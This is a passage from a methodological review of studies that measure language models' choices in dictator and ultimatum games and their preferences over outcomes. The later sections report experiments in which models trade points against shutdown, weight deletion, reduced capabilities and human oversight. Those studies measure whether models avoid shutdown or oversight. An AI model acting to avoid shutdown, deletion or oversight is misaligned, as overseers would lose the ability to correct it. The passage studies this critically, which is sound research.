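Researchers could have found most of the problems in these experiments before querying a model. A researcher can first make a table of the payoffs for every option in every circumstance, then write the wordings from it. For Wang and Zhang's vote, the table would have a row for an exact tie, so the researcher would notice that neither text covers it. Finalizing the list of wordings before seeing any answers also removes the temptation to keep the ones that give a striking result.

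People who don't know the hypothesis should then check the wordings. Each person should read one wording and fill in the payoff table from it. This is a stricter check than asking whether two texts "mean the same", which is easy to answer yes without much thought. If a cell differs between wordings, or a reader has to guess it, the wording needs fixing. The checkers should also say what they are being asked for and whether the phrasing hints at a recommended answer. These checks would probably catch "put first", and also one of Gu and colleagues' paraphrases, which replaced an employee's contribution with "individual input". "Input" can mean hours worked as well as results, and GPT-4.1 answered no only to this version.

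The tested model can also fill in the table, in separate calls. If it enters different payoffs for two wordings, its choices may have changed because it misread at least one of them. A correct table is weaker evidence that the model understood the payoffs when it chose, because it may not work them out when it only has to answer with a letter.

Researchers should keep or drop a wording based on whether it passes the check, not on the answers it produces. "Please identify your preferred option" passes, so it would stay. Dropping it because its results look odd would make the model seem more stable than it is.

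The report should then give the result for each wording, the average, the range and the number of wordings under which the leading option changes. Some of the spread is sampling noise, which the researcher can subtract if there are several calls per wording. Suppose a model is asked 50 times under each of ten wordings, and the share of calls in which it chooses the money averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between wordings. Sampling alone would contribute a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3/50 = 0.004. Subtracting this from 0.15² = 0.0225 leaves about 0.0185, so the standard deviation due to wording is about 0.14.

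Results from settings that give the model different tasks belong in separate rows. If a model chooses the money 90% of the time in a news article and 30% of the time in a vlog script, the average of 60% describes neither setting, and it depends on how many settings of each kind the researcher included.

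## Dictator games: equal splits and the setting of the choice

In a dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The first player, called the dictator, earns the most by giving nothing, so economists usually interpret a gift as a sign of altruism or fairness. The game is convenient for testing language models because the answer is a single number and there are decades of human results to compare it with. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-study by Christoph Engel (2011) in which people gave away about 28% of the money on average.

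Giving also depends on how the experimenter describes the choice. In *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019), 567 people decided whether they or another participant would receive $0.50, with no way to split it. Six versions of the instructions differed only in the verb. When the choice was between "steal" and "don't steal", 29.5% let the other person have the money, compared with 5.0% when it was between "boost" and "don't boost". A second group rated how right or wrong each action was, and the gap between the ratings of the two actions predicted how many people gave. However, only "steal" differed significantly from all the other verbs, and it also suggests that the money already belongs to the other person. Earlier studies that compared giving money with taking it had mixed results.

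Over the six versions, 14.1% of people gave the money away, half of Engel's average. So there is no single human baseline, and it is fairest to compare a model with people who played the same version of the game.

### Equal splits from most models

Einwiller and colleagues had eight models play the dictator game, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They wrote ten neutral instructions and ran each one ten times at temperature 1.0. One instruction told the model to assume it had $10 and decide how to divide the money between itself and a participant. They also tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units (including currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice), changing one at a time.

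Most models typically split the money equally in every condition. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half, as Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often did. But Qwen 2.5 7B favoured itself more often than the other models did. The equal splits are the most reliable part of this result. Each model answered in free text and then extracted the amounts from its own answer, so it could have confused the amount kept with the amount given. That error would make a selfish split look generous but leave an equal split unchanged.

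Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. The long instructions written for the DeepSeek assistant made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, while those written for Claude had little effect. A model may therefore divide money differently with a product's instructions than without them.

Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini was far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because the label doesn't change the options or payoffs. Averaging over the ten instructions couldn't remove the effect, because all ten contained the same label. Changing $10 to 10 bitcoins, however, raises the stakes, so a model can reasonably answer differently. Gemini gave away larger shares of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give smaller shares as the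 amount grows.

### Player, adviser or currency trader

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on a different version of the game, in which the recipient can reject the offer but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Rejection therefore costs the dictator nothing. In the better-known *ultimatum game*, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to make a decent offer.

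They described the game from three perspectives. The model divides a pot with the user, makes an offer to Player B as Player A, or advises Player A. They collected 120 answers per model, varying the size of the pot and whether the model had to give reasons. In a separate set of prompts, they disguised the game as a currency sale. The user has brought home some yen and could exchange them at full value, but an acquaintance wants to buy them, and the user asks what discount to offer. The table gives, as a percentage of the pot, the offers that their regressions imply when the model doesn't have to give reasons. For the two Llama models, the last column comes from the paper's description of the answers. A dash marks models without a figure for the currency sale.

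| Model | Adviser to Player A | Player, offer to the user | Player A, offer to Player B | Adviser on a currency sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 | – |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 | – |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 | – |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 | 39 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 | 53 |
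| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 | 16 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 | 13 |

Mistral Small 3.2 offers 51% when it plays as Player A, but recommends offering 6% when it advises Player A. Cook and colleagues conclude that a model's role may strongly influence its behaviour. But only the adviser's prompt states a goal, ending with a reminder that Player A wants the highest possible number of points. A model that advises Player A to offer almost nothing is following an instruction, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the shift comes from the role.

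Mistral v0.3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended offers of about half even with this reminder. Generosity is unlikely to explain giving away half of someone else's money against that person's stated wish. The models may have confused the game with the ultimatum game. One of Phi 4's justifications was that offers of around 40–50% "are commonly accepted", which matters only if the dictator would lose something when an offer is rejected.

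The currency sale has the same monetary payoffs as the pot. At a discount of p, the buyer gains a share p of the value and the seller receives the rest. If the buyer refuses, the seller gets the full value elsewhere. Most of the models offered less in this version. Cook and colleagues suggest this is because the disguise steers models away from the text about dictator games in their training data, and because it increases the social distance between the parties. Social distance doesn't fit one of their comparisons, in which it made no significant difference whether the buyer was an acquaintance or the user's best friend.

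The disguise changes more than the description, however:

- *Ownership.* The pot "must be divided", which suggests that both players have a claim to it. The yen belong to the user.
- *Role.* The model advises the owner instead of dividing the money itself.
- *Goal.* People usually sell currency to get a good price, so the prompt implies a goal without stating one.
- *The obvious number.* Half is a natural way to divide a pot, but a 50% discount on yen would be bizarre.

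A lower offer in the currency sale is therefore not necessarily a framing effect, and it doesn't show that the model cares less about equality than it seemed to. To isolate the effect of the description, a researcher would have to test all eight combinations of description (pot or currency), role (player or adviser) and goal (stated or unstated), then compare pot with currency within the same role and goal. Ownership could still explain any difference that remained.

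Gemma 3 offered nothing in all four versions in the table, but it was less selfish in some other settings. When asked to help a landlord choose a rent reduction, a choice with the same payoff structure, it suggested about 13%. It also gave more when Cook and colleagues assigned it the personality of a fictional American. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 4B gave more after they induced sadness.

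### Why an equal split is ambiguous

Cook and colleagues interpret the equal splits as inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that can outweigh the wish for money. They adapt a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the dictator gives away a share p of the pot, the value of the outcome to the dictator is

(1 − p) − a·max(1 − 2p, 0) − b·max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for having more than the recipient, weighted by a, and the third is a penalty for having less, weighted by b. Since 1 − 2p is the gap between the two shares, only one penalty applies at a time.

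For offers below half, the third term is zero and the formula simplifies to

(1 − a) + (2a − 1)p.

If a is greater than 1/2, each dollar given away makes the dictator better off until the shares are equal. Giving more than half lowers the dictator's income and widens the gap, so the best offer is exactly half. If a is less than 1/2, each dollar given away makes the dictator worse off, so the best offer is zero. If a is exactly 1/2, the dictator is indifferent between all offers from zero to half.

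Even if inequality aversion is the cause, an equal split therefore shows only that a is greater than 1/2. A dictator with a = 0.6 and one with a = 6 would make the same offer. Under the formula, giving away more than half is also never the best choice, yet Grok, Gemini and Llama often did so in Einwiller and colleagues' study. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), a brief on the ultimatum game, treats altruism as a third pattern alongside payoff maximisation and human-like fairness.

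Several other processes would produce equal splits without any aversion to inequality. Half may be a *focal point*, an answer that stands out, just as models tended to pick salient numbers when nothing was at stake. The model may also recall a textbook result. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, models often referred to the academic literature on these games. Finally, training may have taught the model to give answers that people approve of, and an equal split is hard to criticise.

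A model with a tendency to please the user should offer more when the user is the recipient. In the table above, Llama 4 Maverick fits this pattern, with an offer of 20% to the user and 2% to Player B. Both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than Player B. This is some evidence against flattery of the user as the explanation for their equal splits, but not against a more general habit of giving answers that sound fair.

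Cook and colleagues also ran a check in which the recipient chooses which of the two shares to take. Here a selfish player should divide the pot equally, because the recipient will take the larger share. The models' offers were close to half. But a model that split every pot equally without considering the rules would make the same offers, so the check can't show that the models understood the rules.

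### How strong is the estimated aversion?

Cook and colleagues add random noise to the formula, as in other random-utility models, and estimate a, b and the size of the noise from the offers. They conclude that every language model with usable estimates except Llama 4 Maverick is more averse to inequality than people are.

Their table reports natural logarithms, which readers need to convert before comparing them with estimates in ordinary units. The entry for Mistral Small 3.1 is 0.423, so its a is e^0.423, or 1.53. The human estimate they cite is −0.86, which converts to 0.42. Converting only the human figure would make the model and people look almost identical, although the model's estimate is more than three times as large. After conversion, a is 3.7 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Readers also need to check the letters, because Fehr and Schmidt's original paper uses alpha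 for the dislike of having less and beta for the dislike of having more, while Cook and colleagues use them the other way round.

A more serious problem is that offers from this game can't determine all three numbers. In the model with noise, the probability of an offer is proportional to

exp(value/λ),

where λ is the size of the noise. Below half, the value rises by 2a − 1 per unit of p, so the probabilities depend on a and λ only through the ratio (2a − 1)/λ. Above half, they depend only on (1 + 2b)/λ. The data supply two ratios for three unknowns. For OLMo 2, the published estimates are equivalent to a = 3.68, b = 1.10 and λ = 0.37. With a = 2.09, b = 0.30 and λ = 0.19, the model predicts exactly the same probability for every offer.

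Money and equality always change together in this game. Each dollar given away costs the dictator one dollar and, up to the halfway point, narrows the gap by two dollars. The data therefore can't show how much one matters relative to the other unless something else fixes the size of the noise. Estimates of a may reflect a setting in the fitting program as much as the language model's behaviour, and repeating the same game would not solve the problem. A small estimate of λ is also not evidence that the formula describes the choices well, contrary to what Cook and colleagues suggest, because the same data are consistent with larger or smaller values of λ.

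### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers in an earlier study found that GPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its money, and they interpreted this as fairness. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeat the experiment but multiply whatever the model gives by a factor, so that giving half no longer makes the payoffs equal. This can separate inequality aversion from a tendency to choose half because it is a focal point.

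Suppose the dictator has $100 and the recipient receives $4 for every dollar given. If the dictator gives $20, both players end up with $80. If the recipient instead receives only $0.25 per dollar, the dictator has to give $80 to equalize payoffs, which leaves both with $20. A model that answers "half" by default would give $50 in both cases.

Such games also help measure a. With a multiplier of m, equalising the payoffs is best if a is greater than 1/(1 + m). The threshold is 0.2 for a multiplier of 4, 0.5 for the ordinary game and 0.8 for a multiplier of 0.25. If a model equalises payoffs in the first two games but gives nothing in the third, its value of a lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Money and equality no longer change in a fixed proportion across these games, so a random-utility model can estimate the noise separately from a.

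The table shows what inequality aversion and a preference for half the pot predict in these and other games. The first column of predictions assumes that inequality aversion is strong enough to make the dictator give something.

| Version of the game | Prediction of inequality aversion | Prediction of a focal point at half |
|---|---|---|
| Divide $100 | Give $50 | Give $50 |
| Divide $100, gifts multiplied by 4 | Give $20 | Give $50 |
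| Divide $100, gifts multiplied by 0.25 | Give $80 | Give $50 |
| Divide $100, recipient already has $40 | Give $30 | Give $50 |
| Divide $11 in whole dollars | Give $5 or $6 | Give $5 or $6, or break the rule and give $5.50 |
| Choose between $50 each and $60 for the dictator with $55 for the recipient | $60 and $55, unless a is greater than 2 | $50 each |

In the game with unequal starting wealth, an answer of $50 is hard to interpret. It may reflect a habit of splitting evenly, or a preference for equality that applies only to the money being divided. An answer of $30 is more informative, since a preference for giving half of the pot can't explain it.

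Using an odd sum, such as $11, and allowing only whole dollars removes the equal split and barely changes the game. If a model still gives $5.50, it favors the equal split even when the instructions rule it out. If it follows the instructions, giving $5 and keeping $6 suggests that it puts some weight on its own payoff, while giving $6 suggests generosity or a wish to look generous. A single odd sum isn't enough to support either reading, because the model may simply prefer one of the two numbers.

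The choice in the last row is a stronger test because the equal split leaves both players with less money. Under the formula, the unequal option is worth 60 − 5a dollars to the dictator and the equal one is worth 50. A dictator with the human estimate of a, 0.42, would take the unequal option, but one with OLMo 2's published estimate of 3.7 would give up $10 to avoid a $5 difference. If OLMo 2 chose the unequal option, either the published estimate would be too high or the model's equal splits would have another cause.

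Capraro and Vanzo's all-or-nothing game is another menu without an equal split, and it already has human results. Both options leave the same gap between the players, so inequality aversion gives the dictator no reason to hand over the money unless having more is much worse than having less (by the formula, a has to exceed b by more than 1). A model that regularly gives everything away would be showing altruism or a wish to look good. A researcher could separate the two by varying who benefits, for instance by making the recipient the user in half the calls and a stranger in the other half.

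Unfamiliar payoffs also make it harder for a model to rely on textbook results, but not impossible, because economists have published experiments with multipliers too. Models sometimes mention the literature in their reasons, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have drawn on it.

### Changing the stakes

Raising the sum from $10 to $1,000 tests whether a rule holds outside the game where the researcher found it. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces human offers in a $20 dictator game. The model might do this if instructed to offer a random amount between $6 and $9, or if instructed to be self-interested but fair. The two instructions can produce the same data at $20, so more data from that game would not distinguish them, but the first makes no sense in a $5 game.

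However, a constant share at every stake doesn't show whether the dictator is averse to inequality or is choosing a focal point, because both explanations predict that the dictator always gives half. A change in the share is more informative, because the simple form of neither explanation predicts it.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to play both games with stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees and a starting wealth of 0 or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each of the 20 conditions, at its default temperature. The instructions came from an experiment in India by Andersen and colleagues (2011), who had worded them to elicit low offers.

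A player who wants to earn as much as possible should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, because low offers risk rejection only in the ultimatum game. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not at the highest stake. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to distinguish between the games. The instructions may have contributed to this result. Both versions include the argument that the smallest offer earns the most money, but the argument is longer in the ultimatum version, which also explains why the other player should accept that offer. A model that is easily persuaded would make lower offers in the ultimatum game for this reason alone.

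The advice to offer the minimum also makes the dictator results hard to compare with those of Einwiller and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in nearly every dictator game here, while DeepSeek V3 almost always split the money equally in their study. Both the models and the prompts differ between the two studies. Giving nothing after such advice could reflect selfishness or obedience. The prompt also included an instruction to respond as if human, so the answers may be predictions of how people behave.

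In the ultimatum game, the average offer for stakes up to 20,000 rupees ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1, compared with 19% among Andersen and colleagues' participants. People offered smaller shares as the stakes rose. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's shares also declined steadily, which Polachek and colleagues take as a sign that it may have considered the value of the money. Always offering one rupee could produce much the same pattern. That offer is 5% of 20 rupees but 0.005% of 20,000, and it averages about 1.4% over the four stakes of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000, which is close to Gemini's average. One rupee was also DeepSeek-R1's most common offer. Researchers who vary the stakes should therefore report the amounts as well as the shares, and avoid stakes so small that the minimum offer is a noticeable fraction of the total.

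All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less in the ultimatum game when they started with 493 rupees, although for some the difference was very small. Aversion to inequality in total wealth should make a model offer more when it is richer, so the lower offers are evidence against it. The evidence is weak because the prompt doesn't state the other player's wealth, and offers in the ultimatum game also depend on the risk of rejection.

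### Features inside a model that affect giving

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the studies so far infer a cause from the models' answers. With 100 units to divide and no instructions about character, the model gave away 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. A generous person could give more than half, so the small increase suggests that the equal split acts as a ceiling for this model.

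They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The experiment had four steps:

1. They compared the model's activity under the generous and selfish prompts and selected the 2,048 features that differed most.
2. They sorted some of these features by the kind of task in which they were more active. One group was more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and the other in quick, associative judgements.
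3. They ran the generous prompt again but replaced the activity of one group with its values from the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning features cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the associative features cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features by 0.6.
4. They combined the differences in both groups into one adjustment and applied it under the neutral prompt. Pushing the activity towards the generous side moved offers towards an equal split, and pushing it the other way moved them towards zero.

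The same adjustment worked in other games. In a trust game, where one player invests money with another who may return some of it, a push towards generosity raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and a push towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. Answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment doesn't raise or lower every number.

These results show that the features can change giving, and they make it less likely that equal splits are only a memorised answer to the dictator game. They don't rule out half as a focal point. The selected features promote words such as "split" and "equal" on one side and "zero" and "minimal" on the other, and a feature that made the model more likely to answer "half" would also raise investments in the trust game towards half. Zhang and colleagues report that the adjustment also increased giving in dictator games with multipliers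 of 4 and 0.25, but the size of the gifts matters more here than the direction of the change. Gifts near 20 units with the first multiplier and 80 with the second would indicate a concern for equal payoffs, while gifts near 50 with both would indicate a focal point.

### One average, several kinds of behaviour

A model that gives away 25% on average may give 25% every time, or it may give nothing in half of the calls and split equally in the other half. In the second case, the model never makes a moderate offer, even though its average is moderate.

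Such a mixture can look human when averaged, as Llama 4 Scout's offers do. Across the three perspectives that Cook and colleagues used for the pot, they average about 31%, close to the 28% that people give. But that average doesn't match any of the model's three answers, which include 1% as an adviser and about 45% as a player.

A single prompt can also produce a mixture of offers, which the standard deviation helps to detect. If a model offers only 0 or 50% and averages 29%, the standard deviation is about 25 percentage points. Mistral Small 3.2 offered the user 29% on average, but the standard errors in its regression imply that offers from the same perspective typically varied by about 8 points, assuming 40 answers for each perspective. This is too little variation for a mixture of 0 and 50%, even if all of it came from the offers to the user, so the average seems to describe the model's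 usual offer fairly well.

Fitting the inequality-aversion formula to a mixture of selfish and equal offers gives a misleading result. Suppose a language model offers 0 in half of its answers and 50% in the rest, and the researcher fits the formula with noise to offers in steps of ten percentage points. The best-fitting a is exactly 1/2, which makes all offers from 0 to 50% equally likely. This estimate describes a dictator who is indifferent between selfishness and equality, and it predicts offers of 10, 20, 30 or 40% in two-thirds of the answers, although the language model never made one. Human estimates have the same problem. A person with an a of 0.42, which is below the threshold of 1/2, would give nothing, yet people give 28% on average because some give a lot and others nothing.

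Researchers should report how often a model gives nothing, exactly half and more than half, along with the average amount given. Reporting these figures separately for each wording shows whether a mix of splits comes from the wording or from variation between repeated calls with the same wording.

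## Studies that put the same outcomes through several instruments

Researchers disagree about whether language models have coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices and found coherent preferences in the largest models. Two studies that had models trade points in a game against consequences for themselves found much less consistency. The studies differ in their models, outcomes and instruments, so we can't tell which difference produced the disagreement.

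### Points against pain, shutdown and deletion

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) had nine models choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. The prompt gave maximising points as the goal. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain. In the other, it said that choosing 2 would also bring momentary pleasure. The prompt described the intensity with a number from 1 to 10 or with words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. Each prompt ran 50 times at temperature 1.

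A model counted as making a trade-off if it gave up the three points in most of its answers once the intensity passed some level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, always took the three points at a pain of 1 or 2, took them 30% of the time at 3, and almost never took them above that. Four of the nine models made at least one trade-off, but only Command R+ made one in all four versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain on both scales and never gave them up for pleasure. GPT-4o gave them up for pleasure on both scales, but to avoid pain only on the numeric scale.

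The verbal scale may not have had the order the researchers intended. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but took the points again when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it treated "extremely" as the stronger word. Keeling and colleagues suggest that the two scales may be different tasks for a model, and they don't conclude that a model has no graded representation of pain if it makes the trade-off on only one of them.

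Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with consequences specific to AI: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, human oversight, and free time as a reward. Eight models answered 50 times at each of 11 intensities. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, the study classifies five (10.4%) as coherent, 17 as weak trade-offs and 26 (54.2%) as no trade-off.

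These figures depend heavily on the criteria. A model's choices counted as coherent only if the share of its main choice moved in one direction between level 0 and level 10, without a single reversal, and sampling noise often causes a reversal. Suppose a model exactly follows the smooth curve that Mikaelson and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices about restricted capabilities, taking the three points 99% of the time at level 0 and 6% at level 10. With 50 answers per level, at least one step would go the wrong way in about two out of three experiments. GPT-4o's actual share changed by 90 percentage points, but this still counts as a weak trade-off under the study's criteria. In 11 of the 17 weak cases, the share changed by more than 70 points.

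The "no trade-off" class is also hard to interpret. In 14 of its 26 cases, the model's choices didn't vary with intensity. A model that takes the three points every time is following the prompt, and it may have coherent preferences in which points come first. The only case of gradual adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro on restricted capabilities, comes from a prompt with an apparent copying error, since its scale runs from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable".

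Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown or deletion only to keep earning points. They removed that reason by telling the models that this was the final round. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was then no longer statistically significant, which they interpret as partial support for the explanation. However, the coefficient only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and the new test had ten answers per level instead of 50. With ten, even an unchanged coefficient would have had a p-value of about 0.06.

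Coherence also means different things in the forced-choice study and the points studies. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether one scale of values predicts a model's choices, while Mikaelson and colleagues checked whether choices change steadily with intensity. A model that always puts points first could pass the first test and fail the second. All three studies tested GPT-4o, but each used different outcomes.

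### One set of outcomes, five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes include shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, repetitive work, criticism and memory across conversations. Hung asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, about every outcome through five instruments, with five repeats at temperature 1.

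| Instrument | Score | Source of the wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two outcomes | Fitted utility | Mazeika and colleagues | 2,400 |
| Points game with a numeric scale | Level at which the model gives up the points | Mikaelson and colleagues | 3,000 |
| Points game with a verbal scale | Level at which the model gives up the points | Keeling and colleagues, with a new version for pleasant outcomes | 2,400 |
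| Exchange rate between two outcomes | Logarithm of the rate | New | 2,400 |
| Prediction of the model's own next choice | Fitted utility | New | 1,200 |

The 11,400 answers should produce 3,000 scores, one for each combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat. A utility and an exchange rate have different units, so Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument. The standardised scores show only how an outcome compares with the other outcomes.

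*Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests, treats each measurement as a sample from all the measurements a researcher could have made. It estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in scores. Three models had missing scores, so Hung's estimates come from the other five.

| Source of variance | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Some outcomes score higher than others across all models and instruments | 0.1883 |
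| Instrument × outcome | An instrument raises or lowers an outcome's score for all models | 0.3124 |
| Model × outcome | A model differs from the others on an outcome, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 |
| Model × instrument × outcome | A model differs from the others on an outcome, but only under a particular instrument | 0.1963 |
| Residual | Repeats of the same measurement differ | 0.3279 |

The third and fourth rows contain all the differences between models' preferences. They sum to 0.2242, of which 0.1963 (87.6%) depends on the instrument.

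The *generalisability coefficient* is the share of variance in a measured profile that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce. With I instruments and R repeats of each, it is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/I + 0.3279/(IR)).

For one instrument used once, this gives 0.0279/0.5521, or 0.051. For Hung's five instruments and five repeats, it gives 0.348.

Repeats reduce only the last term. With one instrument and unlimited repeats, that term disappears and the coefficient is 0.0279/0.2242, or about 0.12. The total number of queries matters less than how the researcher divides them between instruments and repeats, as it did with wordings and repeats. One instrument with 25 repeats gives 0.12, five instruments with five repeats each give 0.35, and 25 instruments used once each would give 0.57. With five repeats each, it would take 38 instruments to reach 0.80. Hung uses the 0.051 figure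 to describe studies with a single instrument, but the published ones repeated their prompts 10 to 50 times, so 0.11 to 0.12 is a fairer figure for them.

The coefficient measures how reliably a study can distinguish between models, not how reliably it can rank outcomes for one model, although Hung sometimes describes it that way. For a single model's ranking, the variance in the first row of the table counts as signal, because that model shares the common order, and the variance in the second row counts as error. The same variance components then give a coefficient of 0.65 for the full design and at most 0.30 for one instrument, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 instruments. It is therefore safer to claim that a model prefers engaging work to shutdown than that it minds shutdown more than another model does.

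Because every score is noisy, the five instruments would seem to disagree somewhat even if they all measured the same thing. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model's answers to all five instruments came from a single profile. The share that seemed to depend on the instrument averaged 27.8%, was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the observed 87.6%.

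### Outcomes on which models differ consistently

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome separately. This coefficient shows whether models that score high on an outcome under one instrument also score high under the others.

| Outcome | Variance between models | Variance that depends on model and instrument | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
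| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.624 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 |

Human oversight, at 0.894, was the only outcome above 0.80. Differences in how willing the models were to accept it persisted across instruments. But the 0.894 is for the average of five instruments with five repeats each. A single instrument would reach only 0.36 if used once and 0.63 with five repeats, so another single study could still rank the models differently. The 0.894 is also the highest of 15 estimates from five models, so it is likely to be partly luck.

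Reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory across conversations also had coefficients of zero. Agreement among the models can produce a zero, but it doesn't explain the one for weight deletion, where the models differed a great deal and in different ways under each instrument. A zero also doesn't show that models are indifferent. Hung points out that these outcomes matter for policy, because Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and to interviewing models before it retires them, and has let some Claude models end abusive conversations.

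### How far to trust the estimates

Hung produced this preprint alone during a research sprint. Hung fixed the main analysis rules before collecting the data but did not publicly preregister them. The result held after removing any single instrument or model, with between 78% and 93% of the model-specific variance still depending on the instrument.

The projection of 38 instruments is much less certain. The usual formula for a balanced design gives a standard error of about 0.016 for the model-by-outcome variance of 0.0279. Changing that variance by one standard error in either direction changes the projection to 24 or 88 instruments, but changes the 87.6% only to 82% or 94%.

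The projection also treats the five instruments as a random sample of all possible ones, but they are a few published formats and some new ones, and they fall into families of similar formats. Across the 15 outcomes, the average scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, so they are practically the same instrument. The two versions of the points game correlated at 0.86. If the next 33 instruments were variations on forced choice, they would add almost no information. Agreement within families may also have raised the estimate of 0.0279, in which case even less of a model's profile carries over to a new family.

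Agreement between families was much weaker. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numeric points game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 outcomes. A correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5.

Both negative correlations in the study involve the verbal points game, for which Hung had to write a new version for pleasant outcomes. Hung acknowledges that reversed scores in this game could have caused the negative correlations. It is unlikely that all the scores were reversed, because correcting them would change the correlation between the two points games from 0.86 to −0.86. A reversal of only the scores for pleasant outcomes would be harder to detect.

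Excluding three models may have made the instruments look worse. Only 158 of the 3,000 scores were missing, but Hung's method requires complete data, so Llama 3.1 was excluded because it lacked about five of its 375 scores. A statistical method that tolerates missing scores could have kept it. The five remaining models had similar profiles, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95, while none of the excluded models correlated with them above 0.60. Similar models have fewer differences for any instrument to detect, which raises the instrument's share.

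Each instrument also had only one wording, so part of the effect the analysis attributes to the instrument may come from its wording and would average out over several phrasings of the same method. Only four of the 15 outcome descriptions reproduce a published prompt exactly, so the study doesn't show how well the original studies would have agreed with each other.

### Instruments that measure different things

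Low agreement between instruments may mean that they are noisy measures of the same preference, or that each accurately measures something different. A forced choice measures which of two outcomes a model prefers when no points are at stake. The points game measures when the model stops pursuing the goal it was given, so the result also reflects obedience. A model could reject deletion in every forced choice and still accept it every time in the game because the prompt told it to maximise points.

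The points game also gives each outcome its own scale. In the prompts from Mikaelson and colleagues, level 5 means a 50% chance of deletion, but for shutdown it means the midpoint of a scale that ends at the longest shutdown imaginable. A model that gives up the points at level 3 for deletion and level 6 for shutdown hasn't necessarily ranked deletion as worse, because the levels on the two scales aren't equivalent. A forced choice between deletion and shutdown avoids this problem. When Hung removed four outcomes whose verbal scale varied something other than intensity, such as probability or duration, the share that depended on the instrument fell from 87.6% to 77.7%.

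If the instruments measure different things, adding more of them until the average is reliable would be a mistake. The average would reflect only what obedience, willingness to name a price and preference expressed without a price have in common, which may be very little. Predicting where two instruments should agree, and then testing the prediction, would be more useful. For example, if the points game and forced choice give different results because the model is obeying an instruction to maximise points, they should agree better when that instruction is removed.

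### Stated interests and choices with a price

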